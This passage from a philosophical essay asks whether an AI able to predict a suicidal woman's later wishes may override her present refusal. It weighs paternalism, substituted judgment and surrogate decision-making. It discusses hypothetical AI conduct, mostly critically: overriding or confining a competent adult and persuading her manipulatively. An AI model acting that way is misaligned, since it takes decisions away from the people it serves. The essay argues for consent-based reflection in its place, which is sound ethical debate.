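Suppose this AI knows that a woman who wants to die would change her mind after one conversation with her brother, whom she hasn't seen for thirty years. Neither of them knows this. If the AI respects her refusal, she will die without having that conversation. Among the 1,000 people in the first example, there could be 800 tragedies like this, and a perfect AI could prevent all of them without holding anyone who wouldn't change their mind. Someone who would still respect every refusal may seem to value the refusals more than the people.

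Perfect prediction would also remove one of Mill's main reasons for opposing paternalism, that people usually know their own interests best. The AI might be better than Mara at distinguishing her passing moods from her deep commitments. If it could also predict how good her life would be, hard paternalists would no longer have to worry about overriding people's choices without benefiting them.

This is a strong argument for bringing the brother to see her, and many people would also accept holding her for an hour until he arrived. But it does not show that the AI has authority to decide for her. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided if she had capacity and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. A perfect model would settle the factual question, but the moral claim is about patients who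 cannot decide. When an adult has capacity, the usual principle is to be guided by what she actually wants.

In other decisions too, accurately predicting a person's choice does not give anyone the authority to make it for them. Suppose an AI could predict how every citizen would vote after a year of careful study. An official who cancelled the election and filled in the ballots from these predictions would have taken away people's votes, even if he got every ballot right. Or suppose the AI knows a woman would happily marry Paul if she thought about it for another month. If she refuses him today, nobody may register the marriage.

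Medical practice also separates predictive accuracy from the authority to decide, since surrogates keep their role even though a one-line rule can match their accuracy. Of the 26 experienced surrogates in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported the use of predictors, but a major theme was that surrogates should decide how to use them. Someone could object that an incapacitated patient would be better off if the most accurate predictor decided, but a patient who can decide for herself has a much stronger claim than her relatives to treat a prediction as advice.

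A perfect model would make many true predictions about Mara, but its accuracy would not determine which of them the guardian should follow. It could predict what she would say after a century of reflection, and it could also predict that she will say no tomorrow morning. If it predicts that a reflective Mara would want others to respect her present refusal, premise 1 is false. If perfect accuracy gave a prediction authority, Tomas's guardian could rely on one to justify killing him.

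A perfect model would establish premise 4, but only if premise 1 were true, and it would not support premises 2 or 3. The model would help the guardian most if he turned to hard paternalism, since he could offer much better evidence about Mara's welfare than any real guardian has. Mara could accept all of this evidence and still object that the decision was hers.

### Offering Mara the reflection

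If an AI knows that reflection would change Mara's mind, it could tell her what it predicts and why, and ask whether she wants to reflect and see if it is right. If she agreed and then chose to live, the guardian would have her actual consent and would no longer need a prediction.

Some researchers already use AI in roughly this way. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) starts from the idea that people often form preferences by reflecting, rather than having them ready for someone else to extract, and uses dialogues with a language model to help them work out what they value. Earp and colleagues report that the bioethicists Ballantyne and Style suggested a personalised predictor could draft a patient's advance directive while she still has capacity, so that she could approve or edit it. In both cases the person can reject the AI's mistakes.

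Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 people who refuse accept an offer to reflect, and that they include the same proportion of each group. Then 720 of them change their minds, 180 confirm their refusals, and nobody is overridden. The AI saves nearly as many people as it would by overriding them, without confining the ten steadfast people by mistake. The real proportions might be less favourable, because people who have already thought hard are probably more likely to decline the offer, but it should still come before any use of force.

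For Mara's yes to mean anything, she would need some control over the process, such as choosing who ran it, how long it lasted and what would happen if she still wanted to die. She would also need protection from the AI's persuasion, since a superintelligence might be able to talk her into anything. *DeliberationBench* uses deliberative polls as a standard for judging how language models influence people's views, and Mara's conclusion could similarly be compared with the one she reached after talking to friends and independent advisers. If the two matched, that would be some evidence that the AI had not simply manipulated her. A second, equally capable AI could also argue for the opposite conclusion. If she agreed with whichever AI spoke last, her final answer would be little evidence of what she wanted.

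She might also decline, and after ten years she could reasonably say that she has thought about it enough. The AI might compare her to a version of Fred whom Yudkowsky calls muddled. This Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet would be indignant to find box A empty. But we know Fred wants the diamond, and anyone can open box A and show him that it isn't there. Mara has listened to the arguments for living and rejected them, and she has not set herself a goal that her decision would plainly defeat.

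The AI could then claim that Mara would agree to reflect if she reflected on it. This is the guardian's original argument, applied to reflection instead of life. If the argument fails to justify keeping her alive, it cannot justify forcing her to reflect. If she refused the second offer too, the AI could make the same claim about that refusal. Mara has already had the conversation and the waiting period that a soft paternalist could require. Making her experience fifty possible centuries would be a far greater intrusion, and might leave her with values she does not hold now.

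Some people are unable to reflect, and what an AI should do for them depends on the reason. In a sudden crisis, others should keep the person safe and ask her later. If illness has permanently taken away her capacity, she cannot be asked later, so a surrogate could use a personalised predictor as one source of evidence about what she would have wanted. What she said while she had capacity would be better evidence. The surrogate would also have to take a predicted refusal as seriously as predicted consent.

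The hardest case is reflection that no human being could carry out. The AI might predict what Mara would choose if she could remember thousands of lives and compare them all at once. It could not give the real Mara that ability without turning her into someone whose volition she would find incomprehensible, which is what Yudkowsky means by a long distance. If she accepted such a change, that would be an actual choice. If she refused, she would be declining to become a different kind of mind, not failing to think carefully about her own life, and the AI has no way to ask that other mind for permission.
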